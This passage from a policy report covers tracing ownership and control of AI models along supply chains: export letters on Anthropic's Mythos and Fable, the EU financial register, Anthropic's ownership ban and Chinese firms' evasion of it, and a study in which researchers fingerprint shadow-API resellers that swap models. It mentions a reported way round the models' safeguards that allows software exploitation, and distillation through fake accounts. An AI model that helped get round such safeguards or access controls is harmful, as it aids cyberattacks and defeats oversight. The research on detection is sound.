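The rule may also exceed the bureau's legal powers. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services. According to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that the existing statute authorises the whole rule.

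The government can defend at least part of the rule, because suppliers export the chips and the statute lets BIS control how people use exported goods. The rule treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips. This defence is stronger for a supplier deciding whether to ship than for a foreign data centre that took delivery years ago and now changes customers.

BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls the claim retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's position on earlier data centres as contestable. A company that relied on the old advice now has to decide whether to report conduct it had good reason to think was lawful.

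### The letters on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to the models themselves by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports linked the letter to a company's warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

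To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person using the models, including those who reached them through other firms. Ownership reports would not have helped, because an American company with American owners may employ a Canadian engineer. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, another developer released new models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. In both cases the government dealt with a short list of approved organisations, and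 Mayer Brown's account mentions no requirement to report who owned them.

Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis for the first letter. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, to require licences for foreigners from every country. The department had some factual basis for concern about the models' use in cyberattacks, but that does not explain why a Canadian customer needed a licence.

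A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada asked a court to strike the directive down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The November rule expressly allows BIS to send is-informed letters, but only about chips for data centres. It does not create a general control on model access.

During the episode, Anthropic was able to withdraw two deployed models from all their users, including those it could not identify. A share register could not have shown that it had this control.

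### The financial-sector register

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU already report their technology suppliers in a form that could be adapted for AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing and data services. Firms send this register to their national supervisor, which passes it to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities so they can find suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once.

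The register consists of linked tables, with one for contracts, one for suppliers, and one that ranks each firm by its place in the supply chain. A direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. For each subcontractor, the register records which firm in the chain it supplies, so a supervisor can put the links in order. Subcontractors appear only if they underpin a service that supports a critical or important function and their failure would threaten the service's security or continuity.

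Every supplier has a standard identification code, and the register also records the code of its ultimate parent. Supervisors can therefore search many banks' registers for the same parent, even if its subsidiaries have unrelated names.

If Elmfield were an EU bank and its loan decisions were a critical function, its register would list Cedar at rank 1, Birch at rank 2 and Dunmore as Cedar's ultimate parent. A supervisor could then connect Dunmore to Elmfield's loan applications, which would not be possible from any of the four separate ownership records. The register has a category for software licences, so Alder might appear at rank 3 if Elmfield judged that the service depended on Alder's continuing support.

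The register would still not name the Canadian who owns Dunmore, because the parent's entry is for a company. It also doesn't record who writes the standing instructions, retrains the model or receives its updates. It does include the notice period for ending a contract and how easily the firm could replace the supplier, which help in judging how serious a supplier's threat to leave would be.

Such a register is hard to fill in correctly. In a 2024 trial with nearly 1,000 financial firms, only 6.5% of the registers that the supervisory authorities analysed passed all 116 data checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. Errors included missing mandatory information and invalid identifiers. The trial took place before the duty began, so its pass rate is not a fair measure of later filings. The checks also mainly tested whether the data were complete and consistent, so a register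 could pass them all and still omit a subcontractor the firm did not know about.

The data were imperfect but evidently good enough for their main purpose, identifying critical suppliers. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 of them, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and brought them under direct EU oversight. A few bad entries make little difference for a large cloud provider because it appears in so many registers, but a single wrong code can hide the parent of a small reseller, which may appear in only one.

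### Flow-down clauses and the loss at each tier

Much of this information depends on contracts. A flow-down clause obliges a buyer to impose the same duty on its own customers, who must impose it on theirs. Alder could require Birch to find out who owns its customers, refuse those controlled by certain foreign companies, allow audits and put the same terms in every resale contract. Birch would then bind Cedar to these terms, and Cedar would bind Elmfield. Katten advises data centres to use contracts that prohibit use and resale by restricted companies and give the data centre the right to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract.

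The first weakness is enforcement. Alder can sue Birch for breaking their contract, but in most legal systems it can't sue Cedar unless Cedar's contract gives it that right. If Cedar sells to a barred company, Alder has to persuade Birch to act, and Birch may not want to lose a good customer. By the third or fourth tier, the seller might be a shell company with no assets, so winning damages may be worthless.

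Resellers also have a commercial reason to keep their customers' names from suppliers. If Cedar tells Birch about Elmfield, Birch can offer Elmfield the same model for less. So Cedar will prefer to promise that it has checked its customers rather than name them, and Birch will pass that promise to Alder without seeing the evidence. Each firm may also weaken the terms a little, turning a duty to identify every owner into a duty to make reasonable enquiries.

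Small reporting errors at each firm compound along the chain. Suppose that each firm passes on the clause and reports accurately for 90% of its customers. Alder would get a correct answer about 81% of end users through two firms and about 66% through four. The share would be lower for the users Alder most wants to find, because a company with something to hide will choose a reseller that doesn't check.

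A developer can shorten the chain by forbidding resale without its consent or by requiring each end user to accept terms with it directly. Each subcontract can also give rights to parties elsewhere in the chain. EU rules on financial firms' critical services require subcontractors to grant a bank and its supervisors at least the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the direct supplier does. This avoids the problem of enforcement, provided the bank knows that the subcontractor exists.

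The supervisory authorities wanted to go further and make banks monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for critical services. In January 2025 the European Commission rejected that part of their draft because it exceeded the powers the Act had given them, and the final version left it out. Banks still have to assess the risks of long chains.

The November chip rule relies less on promises. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the buyer that switching them to a prohibited use later would require one. Whoever holds the chips must then get that licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. The United States may struggle to fine a foreign data centre, but it can cut off further supplies of chips.

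A developer can cut off access less precisely when it sells through a reseller. If Cedar won't say which of its customers a barred company owns, Birch can close Cedar's account, but that would also cut off Elmfield and every other Cedar customer. The barred company could still open an account with another reseller.

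## How ownership checks fare against overseas subsidiaries and unofficial resellers

Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell to companies controlled from China and other places where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever those companies operate. No law required this. Developers had usually decided whom to serve based on the customer's location, which they can partly check for themselves. To apply an ownership test, they need to know who the customer's shareholders are, and for that they mostly have to rely on what the customer tells them.

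### What Anthropic's rule covers

Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy Claude even before Anthropic extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in AI, called the extension the first formal public ban of this kind by a major US AI company, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. He expected a modest commercial effect at first because the Chinese groups concerned were already choosing domestic models. The Decoder reported that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that competitors would gain some of the business.

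Anthropic was concerned that home governments could demand data from the barred companies. It also had a commercial concern that these companies could use Claude for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the case, but that China opposes turning technology and trade into political weapons.

Anthropic bars organisations if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region. It says that this includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The word "includes" means that a majority stake is only one example of control. A Singapore firm would probably be barred if a Chinese company owned 40% of it and had the right to appoint its board. If the Chinese company owned no shares but ran the firm under a management contract,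 the case would be harder to classify, because the control wouldn't come from an ownership structure.

The announcement doesn't specify whether to multiply indirect stakes or count each majority stake as full ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a Malaysian retailer, the retailer is acceptable under the first method, which gives the Chinese company a 36% stake, but barred under the second. It also doesn't specify whether to add the stakes of two unrelated Chinese companies that each own 30% of a business.

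Checking the owner's headquarters makes some cases easy. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, has shareholders around the world, but a seller can ignore them because Alibaba is headquartered in China. But the 50% test left out individual owners. If one Chinese businessman owned all of a Singapore company, no company headquartered in China would own any of it, and only the general part of the rule could apply.

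A new version of the regional policy took effect on 12 November 2026, published alongside a wider revision of Anthropic's rules of use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that wider revision as clarifying existing rules. The regional policy now covers companies owned by people from unsupported regions, as well as those owned by companies from these regions. It also states that the ban applies to access through cloud platforms and resellers, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. The ban on a company extends to its employees wherever they are.

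Russian press accounts differ on which companies Anthropic's ownership rule covers. Kommersant describes a ban on firms under the majority control of owners from unsupported regions, while the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) describes a ban on firms that such owners mostly own or otherwise control. The second version would cover a firm run by a minority shareholder from one of those regions. The accounts also differ on what makes an owner "from" an unsupported region. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) refers to citizens of those countries, which would bar a Canadian software firm whose Russian owner has lived in Toronto for 20 years. Anthropic seems unlikely to intend this. According to the-geek.ru, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use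 Claude. It would be odd to treat her differently because she owned the company.

### Enforcement in 2026

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, says that two of them, ByteDance and the Chinese payments company Ant Group, used overseas entities and cloud services. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) attributes the information about Ant to unnamed people who knew of the matter. These articles all repeat the same investigation, so they don't corroborate one another. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts around the world, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

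Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April. It may ask for a government document and a selfie if it sees signs of access from an unsupported region or of unauthorised resale. Users have reported inconsistent results (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, 2026). One said that Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport but later revoked the account. Others said they passed checks with Chinese passports and kept their access. These are self-reports, and some of the closures may have had other causes.

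A passport is also weak evidence because it shows the user's nationality, while the policy depends on where the user is and who owns the user's employer. An engineer with a French passport could work in Paris for a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese retailer, and her documents would raise no doubt.

How much Anthropic can find out about a customer depends on how the customer buys access. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that customer verification varies by access channel and that this may limit its ability to stop malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. When Anthropic sells through a cloud platform, the customer's details may be held by the cloud company, which earns a fee and so has a financial reason to keep the customer.

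Anthropic also has a financial reason to overlook violations, since it loses revenue with every account it closes. But Kommersant reports that Anthropic linked the tightening in late 2026 to its preparations for a stock-market listing, before which it wanted to remove customers who broke the regional policy.

### OpenAI and Google in Singapore

OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Financial Times first reported this in July 2026, and Constantin (2026) summarises the story in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies that the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military.

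The sales were legal. The 1260H list does not stop American companies from selling to the firms on it. The suspended Affiliates Rule does not use that list, so reinstating the rule would not by itself end the sales. The November rule on remote access to chips might affect some of the sales if the models run in data centres outside the United States.

OpenAI's restrictions depend mainly on location. It does not offer its models in China, and it warns that using or reselling its API from an unsupported country can lead to suspension. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary satisfies a location-based rule as long as its staff use the models in Singapore, but Anthropic would refuse it because of its parent. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic says it is the only company to restrict subsidiaries controlled from China. The Singapore sales are consistent with that claim, at least for OpenAI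 and Google.

There is a reasonable case for selling to these subsidiaries openly. The seller has a contract with a customer whose name and parent company it knows, can record how that customer uses the model, and can close the account. If refused, the customer may turn to a reseller, and the developer would then know much less. However, if Anthropic is right about Chinese law, the Chinese government can order the parent to pass on what its subsidiary learns, even if the contract is in Singapore. Usage records would not reveal this, because the transfer would take place within the customer's corporate group.

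Which policy is safer depends largely on what a refused subsidiary does next. Some will give up and use a Chinese model, as Cook expected. Others will look for another way to get access, and there are no public figures on how many do.

### Anthropic's claims about Alibaba

In mid-June 2026, a few weeks before the Singapore sales became public, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a massive scale. In a letter to US senators, it described what it said were fake accounts linked to Alibaba, according to Free Press Journal.

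If the accusation is correct, the same corporate group was buying openly from two American developers and using false identities with a third. An ownership test could have worked on the Singapore subsidiaries, which are registered companies with a known parent, but not on a fake account, where the customer's stated identity is false. Anthropic would have had to spot the accounts by their behavior before it could connect them to Alibaba.

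Some caution about the accusation is sensible because Anthropic competes with Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among China's best known, and has lobbied for stricter export controls on China. Anthropic can see from its own records that many accounts are asking coordinated questions, but it needs evidence about the people behind the accounts to show that Alibaba directed them. "Affiliated" could also mean anything from a core research team to a distant subsidiary.

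### Resellers without a company behind them

Many users in unsupported regions buy access from small unofficial resellers, which may not be companies at all. The best evidence on these resellers comes from researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines "shadow APIs" as services that sell indirect access to closed frontier models on their own credentials, bypass the developers' regional limits, and do not document their source of supply. This excludes official cloud platforms such as Microsoft's and routing services that disclose where they send requests.

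Unofficial resellers don't publish customer lists, so the researchers looked for traces of them in published research code. Of the papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL, 2,113 had code available. In that code, the researchers found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' addresses, added any new resellers they found, and repeated the search until it produced no more.

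This led them to 17 services and 187 papers that had used those services. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the developers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, since official access can be unavailable or too expensive for a student.

The researchers then tried to identify who ran the 17 services. Individuals without transparent or verifiable identities ran 15 of them. Only one had a valid company registration, through China's filing system for internet content providers. Four of the services had closed by the time the paper was written.

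An ownership rule can reveal very little about unofficial resellers. If one unnamed person runs a service, there are no shares to count and no parent company to trace, whichever threshold the rule uses. Even a perfect register of company owners would have no entry for most of these sellers. The owners of their customers are even harder to identify, because a seller that hides its own name is unlikely to ask who owns its customers.

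The researchers could find a reseller only if someone had left its address in public code, something companies rarely do, though academics often do. The 17 services they found are therefore not a count of the market. The share of projects, 21 of 92 or nearly 23%, is more informative, but it describes research papers from two conferences in 2024. The share among businesses could be much higher or lower.

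### Testing which model answers

A buyer who pays an unofficial reseller for GPT-5 sees only the name on the price list. Zhang and colleagues tested whether three of these services, which they call A, E and H, supplied the models they advertised. The researchers chose them for their popularity, public access and range of models. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which software can call a particular model).

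They used a technique called fingerprinting, which relies on the fact that models differ in how they phrase and structure their answers. It works roughly like this:

1. Put a fixed set of questions to many known models and store a numerical summary of how each one answers.
2. Put the same questions to the endpoint under test.
3. Calculate how far the endpoint's answers are from those of each known model.
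4. Take the closest known model as the match.

An endpoint fails if its closest match is not the model on sale. Eleven of the 24 failed, or 45.83%. Another three matched the right model but were much further from it than the developer's own API was. Sorting the 11 failures by developer gives a more detailed picture:

| Closest match | Endpoints |
| --- | --- |
| The advertised model, at a normal distance | 10 |
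| The advertised model, but unusually far from it | 3 |
| Another model or version from the same developer | 7 |
| A model from a different developer | 4 |

In some of the third row's swaps, the buyers may not have received a worse model. An endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked more like the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like its successor. However, one of the two Gemini endpoints cost about seven times Google's own price.

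The four endpoints in the last row matter most for tracing control. If a service sells "GPT-5" but runs a small Chinese open-weight model, OpenAI is not in the chain of control and can't see the requests, change the answers or cut anyone off. A report that started from the advertised name would direct an investigator to the wrong company.

### What a fingerprint can prove

To measure the method's error rate, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so random error can't account for 11 failures. But the substitutes in this trial were all models already in the method's reference set. A real reseller may use a model outside that set, and the method will still match it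 to the closest known model.

This may have happened with GPT-5. At services A and E, the closest match for the model sold as GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, an open-weight Chinese model with nine billion parameters. But on AIME 2025, a test based on a difficult school mathematics competition, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller than one would expect, and suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests. It seems more likely that the fingerprint match was wrong about which substitute was used, or that the services sent different requests to different models. The endpoints still differed from OpenAI's in some way, but the evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B is poor.

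Passing the test does not show that the buyer gets what the developer sells. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.82% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but reduced the computing it could use for reasoning, to save money. Fingerprinting would miss such a change, or a hidden instruction that a reseller added to each request. A service can also change its model after it passes.

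The researchers added a second test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. In most comparisons, it found that the services' answers differed from the official API's. It missed nearly 19% of substitutions in the controlled trial, so it is better at raising suspicion about a service than at clearing one. Neither test can establish intent, because a mismatch could result from fraud by the reseller or from a supplier further up the chain deceiving the reseller.

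Price did not predict accuracy in the sample. Zhang and colleagues say this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but that conclusion is too strong for a sample of 24 endpoints at three sellers. They are more careful about the other 14 services and don't extend the test results to them. The tests ran between September and December 2025 and included no Claude models, so they give no direct information about the resellers that most concern Anthropic.

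Earlier studies that the paper cites also found unreliable access among firms that host open-weight models, which makes the general finding more believable. Those studies covered a different group of sellers, though, so they don't replicate the paper's audit. Researchers can no longer repeat the audit exactly, because some of the services have closed and the others may have changed suppliers. A new sample of resellers that includes the newest models and a few corporate-facing services would be more useful than an exact repeat.

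### How large the evasion is

The only monetary figure for lost control comes from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Customers that the company identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

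Only part of this money came from evasion of the ownership rule. The figure covers all kinds of violations, such as fraud or unauthorised resale by a company with permitted owners, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to identify. The true amount for barred owners could therefore be well below $1.7 billion or, if detection is poor, above $2.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so comparing these figures with the executive's 2025 estimate does not show that evasion has grown several times over.

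The amounts are still large enough to show that a ban in the terms of sale was not enough to prevent these sales. Anthropic collected this revenue before it acted or while it was deciding whether to act.

An ownership rule works best on companies that give their real names. A Singapore subsidiary of a listed Chinese group has a registration number, audited accounts and a legal department that doesn't want to breach a contract, so Anthropic can identify and refuse it after an hour's research. The rule does much less against a company that buys through someone else, and almost nothing against an anonymous individual reseller. It therefore most reliably stops the customers whose behaviour a developer could most easily have monitored.

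Anthropic's ownership rule still makes access harder for large companies, which can't easily build products on a service that may close next month or supply a weaker model without telling them. The rule also gives Anthropic clear grounds to close an account once it learns who controls it. To find that out, Anthropic has to rely on usage patterns, payment records and cooperation from cloud companies, because it can't take the customer's word about who owns it.

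Outsiders can't yet judge how well the ownership test works. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or closed accounts by 12 November. Separate counts of accounts closed for ownership, location and unauthorised resale would show whether the ownership test finds customers that the older location test would have missed.

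## What a report of the whole chain would contain

Most registered companies will file a report if the law requires it, but anonymous resellers of model access will not. A regulator could then record each company's owners and contracts together. The EU's financial-sector register comes closest to this, but it traces ownership only as far as the parent company and does not record who can change a model or write its instructions.

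### Nodes and links

The record would be a network with firms and people as its nodes and two kinds of link between them. An ownership link runs from an owner to a firm and carries a percentage, with separate figures for votes and economic value where they differ. A contract link joins two firms and lists the rights that one of them has over a particular deployed model. Six rights cover most of what firms in the chain can do:

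- hold the weights
- modify the model, including by sending updates
- set its standing instructions
- approve customers
- suspend access
- resell access

Each link also needs a start date, an end date once it lapses, and the name of whoever reported it. The report should list the conditions on any right to suspend access, because a firm that can cut off a customer within minutes has more power than one that must prove a breach and wait three months. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, so the record could include the date of the last test.

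### What existing formats can hold

The Beneficial Ownership Data Standard (BODS), maintained by the transparency organisation Open Ownership, is a format for exchanging ownership data between computers. Open Ownership's *Schema reference* sets out separate records for people, entities and the relationships between them. Dunmore's stake in Cedar would be a relationship with Cedar as its subject, Dunmore as the interested party, "shareholding" as the type and 70 as the exact percentage. If Dunmore disclosed only a range, the record could hold the upper and lower limits. Another record could identify the Canadian behind Dunmore as an indirect owner of Cedar and refer to the two direct links between them. If Dunmore refused to name its owner, the record would contain an unknown person and a reason, so anyone searching the data would see that the owner was undisclosed.

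Contract links are hard to record in BODS. It has one code for rights granted by contract and another for those that depend on a condition, but neither specifies which right it is, so a publisher can describe the right only in free text, which is hard to search. A more serious problem is that the subject of every relationship must be an entity, such as a company or a trust, and a model isn't one. Birch's right to switch off Alder's model would have to be recorded as an interest in Alder, which would wrongly suggest that Birch has power over the company.

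The codes also fit some ordinary company rights poorly, such as a right to appoint the chief executive but not the board. Davies and Low found this in *Describing interests* (2025), which compared the format with ownership laws around the world. They propose replacing the single code with a title, a broad class such as control or economic benefit, and a mechanism such as shareholding or contract. A search could then find every contract that gives control, though the particular right would still be in the title or description. They rejected an exhaustive list of interests because national laws vary too much. Rights over a model should be easier to standardise, since holding weights or closing an account is much the same act in every country.

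Any such extension would probably need a new sponsor. *Pausing development of the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard*, from Open Ownership, announces that version 1 is on hold and reports that only a handful of jurisdictions have ever published data in the format. Open Ownership still supports the current version, 0.4.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a global code for firms, overseen by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). It would prevent a regulator from confusing two companies called Cedar. Its records also link firms to one another, but GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists only six types of relationship. Two connect a company to a parent whose accounts include it, one connects a branch to its head office, and three concern investment funds. None covers licences, hosting or resale, and contracts appear only as evidence of a relationship. The format allows extra fields,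 so a register could add contract links without replacing it.

The LEI records leave out the people at the end of an ownership chain, as Open Ownership notes in describing how it converted the records to BODS. The conversion shows that the two formats can work together. A record of the whole chain could use LEI codes for firms and BODS for their owners, but it would also need a new record type for rights over models and a code for each deployed model.

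### One chain, filled in

To show every role, the invented chain must include one more firm, Fern. Suppose Alder licenses its weights to Fern, which adapts the model for lenders. Fern runs its version on Birch's computers, and Birch sells access to that version. Cedar buys the access and resells it to Elmfield, the lender.

The ownership links are as follows. Small investors hold the rest of Alder and all of Birch.

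| Owner | Firm | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birch | Alder | 30% |
| Fern's founder | Fern | 85% |
| Dunmore | Fern | 15% |
| Dunmore | Cedar | 70% |
| Investor in Chicago | Cedar | 30% |
| Canadian in Toronto | Dunmore | 100% |
| Elmfield's two founders | Elmfield | 60% and 40% |

Five agreements supply the contract links. One is the investment agreement under which Dunmore bought its small stake in Fern.

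| Firm with the rights | Other party | Rights over Fern's version of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | Fern | Send updates, which Fern may refuse; suspend access after a breach, on 90 days' notice |
| Fern | Alder | Hold the weights, modify, resell |
| Fern | Birch | Approve resellers; suspend access on 30 days' notice |
| Birch | Fern | Hold a copy of the weights without modifying it; resell |
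| Dunmore | Fern | Approve resellers |
| Birch | Cedar | Suspend access at once |
| Cedar | Birch | Resell |
| Cedar | Elmfield | Set instructions; suspend access at once |

Suppose the model starts rejecting loan applicants for a bad reason. Elmfield can stop using it, and Cedar or Birch can cut it off the same day. Fern would need a month and Alder three, so a regulator who needs to act quickly should not start with the developer. The problem could have come from Fern, which can retrain the model, or from Cedar, which writes the instructions. Alder could have caused it only through an update that Fern accepted. The regulator could then follow the ownership links from Cedar through Dunmore to the man in Toronto.

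### What each rule would reveal

Now suppose that a regulator applied only one rule to these five firms and traced majority owners to the top.

| Rule | Whom it names | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership of 25% or more | Birch, at Alder; Fern's founder; Dunmore, the Canadian and the Chicago investor, at Cedar; both of Elmfield's founders | Dunmore's stake in Fern; all rights over the model |
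| Ownership of 50% or more | Fern's founder; Dunmore and the Canadian, at Cedar; one of Elmfield's founders | The same, and Birch's stake in Alder |
| Any of the six rights | Alder, Fern, Birch, Dunmore and Cedar | Everyone who owns these firms |

The 25% rule names the most people, including the Chicago investor, who has little power over the model. He has no contractual rights, and Dunmore can outvote him on ordinary matters. The 50% rule leaves him out, but it also leaves out Birch, which is Alder's largest shareholder and whose computers run the model.

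None of the three rules reveals Dunmore's conflict of interest. Dunmore owns most of Cedar, which resells Fern's version, and must approve every new reseller of that version, so it can keep Cedar's competitors out. Both ownership rules connect Dunmore to Cedar but not to Fern, while the rights rule connects it to Fern without showing that it owns Cedar. A 10% ownership threshold would cover both stakes but not the veto over new resellers. To see the conflict, a regulator needs the ownership and contract links in the same record.

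### Proposals that cover part of the chain

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US firms that rent out computing power verify the directors, senior managers and beneficial owners of large customers. Where relevant, these firms would also look into anyone subletting the computing power. They would report to the government any customers that match a high-risk profile.

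Egan and Heim's proposal would connect ownership data to only one contract in the chain, the one between the cloud company and its customer. But they base the threshold for these checks on the computing power used for training, initially at about the level of GPT-4, and exclude the power used to run finished models. Fern could adapt Alder's model with far less computing power than that, so Birch would not have to ask who owns Fern or Cedar.

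*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also recommends linking accounts to real people and firms, partly so that investigators can trace liability. It proposes checking a small group of large companies thoroughly rather than identifying every customer.

Two other proposals start from what an AI system does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to some outputs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. An identifier could link an action to the agent's user, deployer and developers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that people who deal with that system can look up information about it.

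Such identifiers could supply a code for deployed models, which BODS and the LEI lack. They would be especially useful with routing services, where the chain can change from one request to the next. In the example, an identifier of the kind described in *Visibility into AI Agents* would connect a loan decision to Elmfield and Alder. Birch, Cedar and Dunmore would appear only if someone added them to the information attached to the identifier.

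Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the company instead of the model. He points out that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly, and that "the model" may become an outdated unit to regulate. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

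Ball's argument about what regulation should target also applies to control reports, because firms and their contracts change less often than model weights. But his certificate concerns the care a developer takes, and it is voluntary, so a firm with something to hide could choose not to seek one.

The EU's duties for firms that modify a general-purpose model cover documentation and safety, not ownership. None of these schemes shows, for every firm in the chain, both who owns it and what rights it has over the model.

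### Who would file

Developers are the simplest choice to do the reporting, because there are few of them and each knows whom it has licensed. Alder could accurately report that it has licensed Fern. But it has no contract with Cedar or Elmfield, so it would depend on answers about them passed up through several firms.

Cloud companies are also few, have billing records and can refuse service. Birch could check Cedar's owners before opening an account. But Birch doesn't deal with Elmfield, and Cedar would not want to name its customers to a possible competitor. Requests sent through a developer's own API may also not appear in the cloud companies' customer records.

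If each firm filed for itself, Cedar could tell the authority about Elmfield without telling Birch. Both parties to a contract would report it, so the authority could compare their accounts. BODS suits this arrangement. Open Ownership's *Key concepts* explains that each BODS statement is one source's claim at one time, and that claims from different sources can conflict. If Cedar reported that it writes Elmfield's instructions and Elmfield reported that it writes them itself, the authority would keep both statements and know which contract to ask for. The drawback is the number of filers, many of them small firms with no compliance staff.

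Having each firm file still seems the best option, provided that developers and cloud companies help enforce it, for example by refusing to supply any reseller without a filing number. An anonymous reseller could still lie about what it does with an ordinary account, but a registered company would find it hard to operate for long without filing.

### Which deployments count, and when to update

Training thresholds are a poor guide to which deployments matter, since the same model can serve ten people or ten million. Request volume is a better measure, but it misses small deployments with serious effects, such as one used by a court. A list of sensitive uses would cover these, though people would disagree about which uses belong on it.

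Whatever the threshold, some firms will try to stay below it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their payments, as Egan and Heim recount, and Congress later made the practice a crime. If resellers had to report above a million requests a day, Cedar could divide nine million requests equally among ten sister companies, each handling 900,000. An authority could add up the requests only if it knew that the companies had the same owner.

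This supports two levels of reporting. Every reseller would file a short statement naming its owners, and only those whose corporate group as a whole exceeds the threshold would also report their contracts. Any firm that holds the weights of a frontier model should report its contracts too, however few users it has. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to catch customers who split their work among providers, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. A government register would not require rivals to share customer lists with each other.

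Yearly updates would be cheap, and firms are used to them. LEI issuers re-check each firm's data against a third-party source at annual renewal, according to GLEIF's *Level 2 Data*. But the main sales routes for frontier models changed several times during 2026, so yearly updates would be too infrequent. A duty to report every new version of a model would mean almost weekly filings with no new information about control.

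A better trigger is a change in who has one of the six rights or who controls one of the firms. Cedar would then report a new contract that let Birch write its instructions, but it would not report a new price. Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline for most changes. Transfers of weights may need advance notice, since nobody can reliably recall a copy. Firms would object that this delays their deals, so the notice period should be short and the authority should not have to approve each transfer.

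### Who could read and check it

An open record lets outsiders find errors. When outsiders downloaded the UK register, they found infants listed as controllers. An open record would also let a cloud company look up a reseller before supplying it. But publishing the full record would expose contract terms and personal details.

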